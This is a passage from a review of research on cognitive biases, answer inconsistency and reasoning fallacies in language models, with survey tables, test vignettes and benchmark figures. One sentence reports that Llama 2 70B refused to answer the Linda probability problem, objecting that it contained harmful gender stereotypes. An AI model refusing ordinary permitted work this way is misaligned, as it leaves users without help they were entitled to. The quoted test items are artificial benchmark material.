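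The example for representativeness is much weaker. An electrician and a therapist are in a room, one in overalls and boots, the other in dress trousers and a shirt, and the question is which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count picking the person in the shirt as biased because they regard both people as equally likely. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the person in the shirt is more likely to be the therapist. If many of the other questions work this way, the 53% partly measures good guessing.

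The test for prospect theory has the same problem as the loss-aversion test by Malberg and colleagues, in that it can count reasonable caution as bias. In the example, a model chooses between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, so taking the certain 100 counts as biased, although a cautious person could reasonably choose it.

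### Model size and prompt detail

Knipper and colleagues found that larger models gave fewer biased responses, up to a point. The clearest evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, whose members differ mainly in size. The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, is in billions:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased responses | 57.3% | 54.4% | 40.5% | 38.9% | 33.7% | 30.6% | 30.6% |

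Increasing model size from 32 to 72 billion parameters made no difference. Knipper and colleagues also report a figure of 39.5% for the benefit of size, but they describe it in one place as the share of cases in which models above 32 billion parameters reduce bias and in another as the largest reduction, so its meaning is unclear.

Training seems to matter as well. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave biased responses 20.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for Qwen2.5-32B, which has the same number of parameters. On framing questions, the rates were 18% and 40%. Knipper and colleagues' results for this pair also show large differences on representativeness (41% against 60%) and interpretation (13% against 29%), although they conclude that reasoning models have an advantage only on framing. The advantage can vanish in smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the answers of the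 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the ordinary one.

More detailed prompts slightly reduced the average share of biased responses, from 39.0% at the lowest level of detail to 34.5% at the highest. Availability bias fell the most, from 28% of responses at the lowest level to 13% at the fourth. One availability question asks whether to take a flight after hearing about a plane crash. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, answered it well by pointing out that crashes are very rare.

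Overattribution increased when prompts were more detailed. Biased responses rose from 33% at the lowest level of detail to 48% at the third, a larger increase than the 8.8 points Knipper and colleagues report in their text. In their example, an employer interviews a highly qualified candidate who seems irritable, and must decide whether to ask if something is wrong or reject the candidate. Knipper and colleagues suspect that longer prompts draw attention to the misleading cue.

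The improvements cannot be credited to information alone, because the third and fourth levels also break the task into steps or describe a good answer with words such as "objective" and "fair". Such prompts ask the model to avoid bias, and only the fifth level adds true background facts about the scenario. Results from the third and fourth levels are therefore weak evidence of what happens when an ordinary user just describes a situation at greater length.

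### Preferences and beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, divided classic experiments into questions about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble, and questions about beliefs, such as how probable an event is. They put 6 preference questions and 10 belief questions to 12 models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. They classified each answer as rational, human-like (matching the usual human error) or other.

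One preference question tests for the framing effect with money. In the first scenario, you have received $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both, you end up with either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first scenario and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, even though both scenarios were in the same prompt. Llama 3 70B took the certain amount both times in every run.

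These models did much better on belief questions. All four solved the Linda problem in every run, and none committed the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. Gemini 1.0 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 1.5 Pro, had done so for only two.

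Across the four model families, the newer large models were 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer a belief question rationally. On preference questions, they were 23 points less likely to answer rationally and 27 points more likely to give a human-like answer. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Larger models also gave fewer rational answers to preference questions than smaller models of the same generation. They gave more human-like answers too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

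The evidence for the preference half of this contrast is weak. It rests on six questions, and some of the older models may have looked rational by accident. In the money question, the certain amount was option B in both scenarios, so a model that always picked B would count as rational. A model that gambled both times would count as "other", although its choices are just as consistent. The belief questions are famous, so some of the improvement on them may come from models having seen them in training.

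A forecasting task gave Bini and colleagues a way around memorized answers. A computer generated series of numbers by the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is a random shock and ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of each value carries over to the next. People tend to overestimate ρ. With μ set to 0, a last value of 30 and a ρ of 0.2, the best forecast is 6, but someone who perceives a ρ of 0.6 will predict 18. The six models that could read charts saw 40 values and then made five rounds of forecasts. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro perceived roughly the true ρ when they forecast the next value, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated it as people do.

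This result supports the view that large models hold more accurate beliefs. But the large models also overestimated ρ when forecasting five steps ahead, and even their forecasts of the next value got worse when Bini and colleagues told them the form of the rule. The division by size is also doubtful for OpenAI's models. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4 but give no parameter count for it, and GPT-4o was newer and scored higher on a standard test of knowledge.

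A second task tested preferences. The same six models looked at 1,000 share-price charts and decided how much to invest in each share. People invest more when the visually striking parts of a chart show good returns. Bini and colleagues report that the large models relied more on this feature than the small ones. But the small GPT and Gemini models reacted slightly in the opposite direction from people, and adding the estimated effect of size puts the large models' reaction close to zero. Only Claude 3 Opus clearly reacted in the same direction as people.

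Asking the models to be rational had a small effect. When Bini and colleagues added a sentence telling each model to think of itself as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. The increase for beliefs was only weakly significant. Telling the models to act like ordinary retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions.

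More elaborate instructions did not help. On three preference questions, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility produced no significant improvement over the single sentence. A summary of the human errors, followed by an instruction to avoid them, reduced the rate of rational answers by about 29 points. Bini and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. A page describing how people choose between gambles may also have led the models to choose the same way, with the one-sentence instruction at the end too weak to counteract it.

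### Effects of order and frequency

Some biases depend on the position of information rather than its content. Primacy bias favors what comes first, and recency bias favors what comes last. In *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, Guo and Vosoughi (2024) found that such effects are widespread across tasks and models.

Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, tested for both of these biases and for two that involve frequency. Common token bias is a preference for answers made up of common words. Majority class bias is a preference for the answer that occurs most often among the examples in a prompt. The researchers gave models of different types and sizes simple and complex versions of the same datasets, and found that complexity strengthened some but not all of the biases. A model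 that passes a bias test on short, simple questions may therefore fail on longer or harder ones.

Mina and colleagues also found that some of what earlier researchers had called common token bias was primacy or recency bias. If a common word always appears first in a list of options, researchers can't distinguish a preference for the word from a preference for the position unless they change the order.

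Order effects in models may also differ from those in people. In human experiments, whether early or late evidence has more influence depends partly on whether people update their judgment as they go or only at the end. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested language models for the same pattern and found that many diverged from it.

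### The surveys compared

The table shows results from the three surveys, which use different scales. The first results column gives average signed scores, or GPT-4o's score alone where marked. The second gives the share of biased responses. The third gives the number of large models, out of four, whose answers were mostly human-like.

| Bias | Malberg and colleagues | Knipper and colleagues | Bini and colleagues | Overall |
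|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | +0.41 | 47% | 3 of 4 | Human direction |
| Hyperbolic discounting | +0.24 | Not tested | 3 of 4 | Human direction |
| Ambiguity aversion (avoiding unknown odds) | Not tested | Not tested | 4 of 4 | Human direction, but only one question |
| Anchoring | +0.39 | 37% | 2 of 4 | Human direction in most models, absent in some |
| Overattribution | +0.18 (GPT-4o) | 43% | Not tested | Human direction, strength disputed |
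| Availability | +0.13 (GPT-4o) | 17% | Not tested | Weak |
| Loss aversion | +0.33 | 40% | 2 of 4 | Disputed |
| Representativeness | Not tested | 53% | 0 of 4 (Linda problem) | Disputed |
| Confirmation | 0.00 (GPT-4o) | 12% | 1 of 4 | Mostly absent |
| Gambler's fallacy | Not tested | Not tested | 0 of 4 | Absent |
| Status-quo bias, disposition effect | Negative | Not tested | Not tested | Reversed |

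Surveys sometimes disagree even about the same model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.41 for anchoring in the survey by Malberg and colleagues but gave only rational answers to the anchoring question in the survey by Bini and colleagues. A likely reason is that Bini and colleagues used a version of the 1974 experiment, which asks for a percentage that a model may have learned in training. Malberg and colleagues asked for a budget share, which no model could have memorized. An anchor can influence a model more when the right answer is unknown, as it usually is when people ask for an estimate, so the budget test is probably the better guide to practical use.

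The same problem appears with confirmation bias, even in closely related models. Llama 3 70B made the usual human error in 76% of its runs on the card selection task, which Bini and colleagues used to test for this bias. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, gave biased responses to fewer than 1% of the confirmation questions by Knipper and colleagues. In one of those questions, a doctor tells a patient who suspects flu that it might be strep throat. Choosing cards that could disprove a rule is a logic puzzle, while taking a doctor's doubts seriously requires little logic, so doing well on one test is little evidence that a model will do well on the other.

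A survey's scoring method and choice of biases can change how models rank. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models on 30 biases and penalized any shift between two prompts, in either direction. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average bias magnitude, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had one of the lowest. Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on eight biases and penalized particular answers. Llama 3.1 70B ranked 12th best in that survey and Gemini 1.5 Flash 28th, so a buyer choosing between the two would pick Llama based on Knipper's survey and Gemini based on Malberg's.

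The surveys also report different effects of model size, but they compared different things. Knipper and colleagues included many very small models, which made the most mistakes, and found little improvement above 32 billion parameters. Bini and colleagues found that larger models did better on questions about beliefs but not on questions about preferences. An average over both kinds of question, like the one by Malberg and colleagues, could easily show no relation to size.

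Differences between older and newer models probably explain part of the dispute over loss aversion. The 2024 models averaged +0.33 on the test by Malberg and colleagues, while the newer models in Kraishan's study had a negative average on five of the same tests, which suggests that newer models are more willing to take the gamble. The comparison is rough because the scoring formulas differ and Kraishan's average was not clearly different from zero. Even framing, the most consistent result in the table, may not be universal, since researchers reported a reversed framing effect in October 2026.

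None of the three surveys includes a model released in 2026. Bini and colleagues published their paper this year, but the newest models they tested date from 2024. The newest models in the survey by Knipper and colleagues, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, date from 2025. The percentages in all three surveys describe the models tested and should not be read as error rates for the systems now in use.

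## Different answers to the same question

Survey results are averages over many answers, but a person who wants advice from a model usually asks once. If the model answers the same question differently each time, that one answer may be far from the average. Inconsistency is a separate fault from bias, because a model can have either without the other.

### Scatter and shift

Suppose two models recommend what percentage of a marketing budget should go to social media. Each answers five times without an anchor and five times with a high one:

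| | Without the anchor | Average | With the anchor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 |
| Model B | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 |

The anchor raises both models' average answers by 10 points, so the models are equally biased, but only Model B is inconsistent. A tester who took one answer with the anchor and one without it from Model B could find a shift anywhere between −30 and +50 points.

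Averaging repeated answers reduces their inconsistency but does not remove the anchor's effect. If answers vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n answers has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For Model B, σ is about 14 points, so an average of 100 answers would typically fall within 1.4 points of the long-run value, which is still 50 when the anchor is in the prompt.

A majority vote has the same limit and can even lower accuracy. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 11 answers will be right about 75% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 25% of the time.

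The answers also have to be independent. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) had models give five weighted estimates in a single response, where each estimate depends on the text before it. In one test, Jhang told the models that an event had happened and measured how far their probability for it fell short of 100%. Compared with asking for one number, asking for five reduced this shortfall by 4.2 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 but increased it by 10.7 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

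### Seven models, twelve tasks, ten runs

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi ran the best-known test of cognitive biases that also looked for inconsistency. Between 29 August and 22 September 2023, they gave seven models nine classic problems and three easier versions. Each model answered each problem ten times, in a new conversation every time, for a total of 120 runs per model:

| Model | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, faulty reasoning | Usual human error | Other error | No answer |
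|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Bard | 35.8% | 23.3% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 4.2% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.0% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 70.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 19.2% | 16.7% | 60.8% | 0.8% |

Of the seven models, GPT-3.5 made the usual human error most often. All seven made other errors more often than the human one, and these were often mistakes in arithmetic or logic. In one run of the Linda problem, Llama 2 70B refused to answer and objected that the question contained harmful gender stereotypes.

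The easier versions, which help people, clearly helped the models on only one task. That task asks how likely it is that a friend has HIV after a positive test, and its easier version replaces percentages with counts of people. Claude 2 improved from three correct answers out of ten to all ten, and GPT-3.5 from one to six. On the card selection task, GPT-4 fell from nine to six when the cards became stamped letters, although Llama 2 70B rose from one to four. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models had seen the classic versions in training. The third task, the Monty Hall problem about switching doors on a quiz show, left little room for improvement because six of the seven models already answered the classic version correctly in every run.

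Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe the answers as highly inconsistent, but they do not calculate a consistency score. The journal version of their paper does report the share of correct final answers for each task, and that is enough to calculate one. A suitable formula comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*:

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²,

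where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeds at a task. A task contributes 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The results are 0.86 for Bard, 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.52 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Claude 2. GPT-4 gave the right final answer in 81% of runs and Bard in only 59%, yet Bard was far more predictable. It was always right or always wrong on eight of the twelve tasks, GPT-4 on only five.

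This score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound. Bard gave the right answer in all ten runs of a task about distributing marbles, but its reasoning was never sound. The score also doesn't show whether a model that always fails gives the same wrong answer each time.

These results are also specific to the models and prompts of 2023. GPT-4 solved the Linda problem in six of ten runs here, but in all 100 runs of the later survey by Bini and colleagues, who set the temperature to 0.5.

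Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call this inconsistency another form of irrationality and a way models differ from people. But experiments on people normally ask each person once, so the comparison lacks human data. In a published comment, *Biases, evolutionary mismatch and the comparative analysis of human versus artificial cognition*, Sacco (2025) argues that shortcuts that look irrational today may have served people well in small-scale societies, which echoes Gigerenzer's objection to abstract standards. This defense suits systematic bias better than inconsistency, because a model that gives contradictory answers to the same factual question is wrong at least once by any standard.

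### Legal questions asked repeatedly

Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, tested six models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.0, on 1,000 bar exam questions and 240 reasoning items, among them conjunction and card selection tasks. They found no significant correlation between legal and reasoning scores in any model. However, their p-values are consistent with correlations computed from only seven pairs of scores, and a correlation over so few pairs must exceed about 0.75 to be significant.

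They also report that all six models gave inconsistent answers to identical prompts, but they do not say how often. They used the default settings, which normally include random sampling, yet they rule out sampling as the cause. They also spread five rounds of testing over 30 days, so changes to the models may have caused some of the differences.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, provide much better evidence. They wrote up 500 US appeals court cases in which one judge had dissented, changed the names, and asked which party should win. Each model answered each question 20 times at a temperature of 0. A question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest:

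| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude was by far the most stable, but it agreed with the courts no more often than GPT-4o did. The models were also largely unstable on different questions. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

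The percentages depend on the number of runs. If a model gives the less common answer 2% of the time, that answer will appear in a set of 20 runs only about a third of the time, so more runs would have revealed more unstable questions. But for many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini, only a few answers differed from the most common one.

A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the same considerations differently. On questions that divide judges, both answers may be defensible, but the outcome is still arbitrary if it depends on which run a lawyer sees. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin.

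### Repetition and rewording in newer models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Each agent attempted 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. It attempted each task five times, at a temperature of 0 if the model allowed it.

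Even the newest models often succeeded in one run and failed in another, and consistency improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task. Measuring consistency over five runs tends to make an agent look more consistent than it is. For example, an agent that succeeded by coin toss would score 0.2 on average on the scale from 0 to 1. But agents that work in many steps have many chances to diverge, so these results probably overstate how much the same models would vary on a short vignette.

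*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports that small models show low consistency when multiple-choice questions are repeated, even though each answer is only a single letter.

To test the effect of rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, for example replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". Sensitivity to paraphrasing varied widely between models, with modest improvements in the newest ones. Surprisingly, most models were more robust to technical faults, such as a tool returning an error, than to paraphrasing.

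Their rewording score divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original instructions, with a maximum of 1. The score can miss inconsistency. If a model fails ten tasks with the original wording and ten different ones after rewording, its accuracy has not changed, so it gets a perfect score. A tester has to compare the answers task by task to detect such changes.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measures how often small changes to a text reverse a model's verdict on it. Adding colloquial particles reversed 12.0% of a Llama model's verdicts. Each type of change on its own reversed about 2% of a GPT model's verdicts, and newer or larger models generally reversed fewer.

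Rewording can also reveal a framing effect, a bias in which a change of wording, such as from "lives saved" to "lives lost", consistently moves answers in the same direction. A model is inconsistent if harmless rewordings move its answers in no particular direction. To tell the two apart, testers need several paraphrases of both the control and the treatment prompt, not just many runs of one pair.

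### Four sources of variation

| Source | What changes between answers | Does temperature 0 remove it? | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random choice of tokens | Yes | Compare runs at temperature 0 with runs at the usual setting |
| Computation | Rounding in the model's arithmetic | No | Repeat the prompt at temperature 0 |
| Rewording | The prompt | No | Run several paraphrases several times each |
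| Silent update | The model or the provider's software | No | Repeat the same prompts weeks later |

Variation in computation is the least obvious of the four. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. A computer that kept three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Language models use more digits, but they perform so many additions that the order can still affect the result.

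The order can change because providers process requests from several users in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites work at Thinking Machines Lab showing that rerunning the same batch can give identical results every time, but a prompt's scores change slightly when it is processed in a different batch. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), this can change which token ranks first when the top two scores are nearly equal. Every later token depends on that choice, so a rounding difference near the start of a legal analysis can lead to a different verdict.

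*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these effects on token probabilities across several types of hardware and batch sizes. Models that assign probabilities close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive to these effects, and short answers are less exposed because they contain fewer tokens.

Users can't easily tell when a provider has silently updated a model. OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the company provides a system fingerprint to help users track changes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used dated model versions, which reduces the risk of an unnoticed change. Jhang recorded the model names requested in 2026 but could not verify whether the providers had changed the service behind them.

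### Does temperature 0 solve the problem?

Temperature 0 makes tests easier to reproduce, but it does not guarantee identical answers, as the legal results show. It is also unavailable on many reasoning models. OpenAI fixed the temperature of its reasoning model o1 at 1, yet o1 was unstable on only 28% of the 50 legal questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave it (with a margin of error of 12 points), compared with 43% for GPT-4o at temperature 0. A low temperature is therefore no substitute for measuring a model's consistency.

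Engineers can remove the remaining variation with software that performs the additions in the same order regardless of the batch, and *Stochastic CHAOS* describes systems that produce identical outputs this way. Identical outputs help people reproduce exactly what a model did when debugging or auditing it, but they can also hide how uncertain an answer is. Suppose one model favors the first party in a lawsuit with a probability of 51% and another with 99%. If they had to answer immediately, both would name the first party as the winner every time at temperature 0. A trivial rewording of the question could reverse the first model's answer, but the user couldn't tell that from the repeated answers.

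Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi kept the default temperature partly because most users do and partly to see the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* opposes deterministic inference altogether, calling variability the heartbeat of artificial cognition. Variation is useful information even to someone who rejects that view. Ten runs at the default setting would probably split for the 51% model and agree for the 99% model, showing which answer was close to a coin toss. But if an anchor had produced the 99%, the ten runs would agree on the biased answer.

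## Reasoning fallacies that models commit or fail to spot

A model can commit a fallacy in its own reasoning or miss one in a text it is asked to check. Avoiding fallacies and spotting them need separate tests, because a model that reasons well may still approve a bad argument, and being able to define many fallacies may not stop a model from affirming the consequent when it solves a problem.

### Belief bias in syllogisms

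A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Its validity depends only on its form, so what we know about whales and parrots should not matter here:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All mammals breathe air. Whales are mammals. So whales breathe air. | All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. So whales can walk. |
| Invalid | All mammals breathe air. Whales breathe air. So whales are mammals. | All mammals breathe air. Parrots breathe air. So parrots are mammals. |

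The argument that whales can walk is valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were, but its premise about mammals is false. The argument that whales are mammals is invalid, because an argument of the same form would also conclude that parrots are mammals. Someone with belief bias tends to get both wrong. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid ones with unbelievable conclusions, but that effect was weaker.

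Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new reasoning problems so that the models would not have seen them in training. The final version of their paper compares 985 people in the UK with five models from 2022 and 2023: Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2. The people and all five models judged syllogisms more accurately when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not. Their main error was to accept believable conclusions that did not follow from the premises. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 relied more on content than on logic.

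The researchers also replaced the familiar nouns with nonsense words, which nobody has beliefs about. Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 called these arguments valid whether or not they were. Part of what looks like belief bias in these two models may therefore be a general tendency to answer "valid".

A second task used much simpler inferences. Given "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", people and models chose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Nearly all of them did well, and Lampinen and colleagues detected no effect of belief on accuracy. But the models were less confident when the conclusion contradicted common knowledge, a difference that accuracy scores alone would not show. Confidence here is the gap in probability between the top answer and the runner-up.

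### The Wason task with realistic rules

In Wason's card selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel, there is an even number". Most turn over the A and the 4 when they should turn over the A and the 7. They confuse the rule with its converse, "if there is an even number, there is a vowel". The same confusion makes affirming the consequent tempting.

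The task becomes much easier when the rule is familiar, even though the logic is the same. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether models also benefit from familiar content. One of their realistic rules was that passengers traveling abroad must have shown a passport, and one of their arbitrary rules was "if the cards have a plural word, then they have a positive emotion". People and models had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one-in-six chance of being right.

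The people did no better than chance overall, even though some could earn a bonus for the right answer. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people. Like the people, they did better on realistic rules, although this advantage was only marginally significant in two of the five models.

The models' mistakes were less like people's than their scores suggest. People often chose the two cards that match the rule, such as the A and the 4. Models made this mistake less often than people but more often chose a card the rule does not cover, such as the K. However, Lampinen and colleagues scored each answer by how much the question raised its probability. When they used raw probabilities instead, some of the models' errors looked more like people's.

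All five models are now obsolete, but the task was still not trivial for their immediate successors. Llama 3 70B made frequent errors in the survey by Bini and colleagues.

### Human-like fallacies in 38 models

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which newer models mostly solved syllogisms, although content and the order of the premises still affected the answers. Their own test problems are harder and are based on the erotetic theory of reasoning, a theory of how people ask and answer questions in their heads.

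According to this theory, people treat a list of alternatives as a question and the next piece of information as an answer to it. They then discard the alternatives that don't match the answer, sometimes too early. For example, suppose that in a card game, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

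It does not follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king even if the alternative about John is true. But about 60% of people say that Mary has an ace. Sally's king matches the alternative about Mary, so they forget about John.

Richardson and colleagues used software to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They presented these as, for example, an alchemist's notes on cosmic dust, which no model is likely to have seen in training. The 38 models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each had to state what, if anything, followed from the premises. A program then checked whether the answer followed and, if it did not, whether it was the predicted fallacy. The main measure was

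fallacy rate = predicted fallacies / all logically incorrect answers.

This share rose with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena (a rank correlation of 0.36, p = 0.03). The share can rise even when a model commits fewer fallacies, if its other errors fall faster, so the correlation doesn't show that better models reason worse. Suppose a weak model gives 60 wrong answers to 100 problems, and 15 of them are human-like fallacies. A stronger model gives 30 wrong answers, of which 12 are human-like fallacies. The share rises from 25% to 40% because fallacies fall only from 15 to 12, while other errors fall from 45 to 18.

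In this study, however, accuracy was unrelated to the Chatbot Arena rating. The models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly on average, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%. If the fallacy rate rises while total errors stay constant, the number of fallacies should rise too, but Richardson and colleagues found no significant increase. The trend in the fallacy rate is therefore weak, and a linear fit on the rating accounts for only about 13% of the variation.

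Differences between individual models were much larger. The paper's percentages and test statistics imply roughly 25 human-like fallacies for GPT-4.5 and 110 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models have almost the same rating. They imply only 2 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. This result suggests that the fallacies are avoidable, but one model is too little evidence to establish whether reasoning training prevents them.

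Richardson and colleagues kept only problems expected to lead people into a fallacy, so the low average accuracy is weak evidence of how models do on ordinary logic problems. They also limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of reasoning, which may have stopped some models before they finished.

Reversing the order of the premises, which does not change the logic, significantly reduced the fallacies in 27 of the 38 models. In GPT-4.5, it turned 68% of the fallacies into correct answers. The theory predicts such an effect, because a statement that comes before the question cannot yet serve as an answer to it. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) reports that people also commit this kind of fallacy less often when the premises are reversed. Some of the improvement in models may be due to inconsistency, though, since a model that answered wrongly once might have answered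 correctly on a second attempt with the premises in the same order.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests 16 smaller open-weight models, including some reasoning models. It varies the length of a chain of deductions, the amount of distracting information, and whether the premises contradict each other. The models had the most trouble with contradictions. This is a serious weakness because in classical logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. The reasoning models' performance also depended on whether the contradiction came before or after the chain, but the better position differed from model to model.

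### Checking single steps of reasoning

Some developers hope to improve models by having them find and correct their own mistakes. This works only if a model can recognize a faulty step when it sees one. To test this, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, created FALLACIES, a dataset of 4,640 reasoning steps. It covers 232 types of fallacy, each with ten faulty steps and ten correct ones. GPT-4 drafted the faulty steps, and human experts revised them and then repaired each one with as few changes as possible. The models had to say whether each step was correct:

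| Model | Formal fallacies | Informal fallacies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 87.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-14B | 74.7% | 88.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.1% | 87.9% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.3% | 88.2% | 80.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 69.8% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 43.0% | 70.2% | 56.6% |

Guessing would score 50%. Of the 19 models tested, 16 did worse on formal fallacies than on informal ones. This may be because many informal fallacies in the set have conclusions that sound absurd, so a model can reject the step without analyzing it. In one example, the conclusion is that a store should replace broken stirrups because their owner had to walk home in the rain.

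The question put to the models was also slightly ambiguous, because it asked whether a step was "correct", not whether it was valid. One faulty step argues that if you have a pinna (the visible part of the ear), you can hear; you have no pinna; so you cannot hear. The repaired version starts from "if you do not have a pinna, then you cannot hear". That makes the step valid, but the new premise is false, so a model could reasonably answer that the step is not correct.

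Even GPT-4's score would be too low for checking long arguments. If a model judged each step correctly 87.7% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would judge every step of a ten-step argument correctly only 27% of the time. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, because it had written the first drafts. Giving the models definitions of the fallacies did not appear to help. Hong and colleagues ran these tests in late 2023, so the scores are a historical baseline.

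### Trick questions and false alarms

*RuozhiBench* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 677 questions, in Chinese and English, that contain deceptive reasoning or misleading premises. Of the 17 models tested, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, did best with 62% accuracy, while people scored over 90%.

Xu, Ding and colleagues object in *Socrates or Smartypants* that translating such questions directly from Chinese loses some of the context needed to understand them. For their own benchmark, SmartyPat-Bench, they selected 502 posts from an English-language Reddit forum where people post deliberately bad science questions. One post asks why meteors always land in craters, which reverses cause and effect. The researchers mixed the posts with 502 sound sentences from the web and asked nine models, released in 2024 and early 2025, which items contained a fallacy.

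The models missed almost no fallacies but raised many false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, found a fallacy in the advice that beginners should start with a flat board. The overall measure was the F1 score, which combines the number of fallacies found (TP) with the numbers of false alarms (FP) and missed fallacies (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

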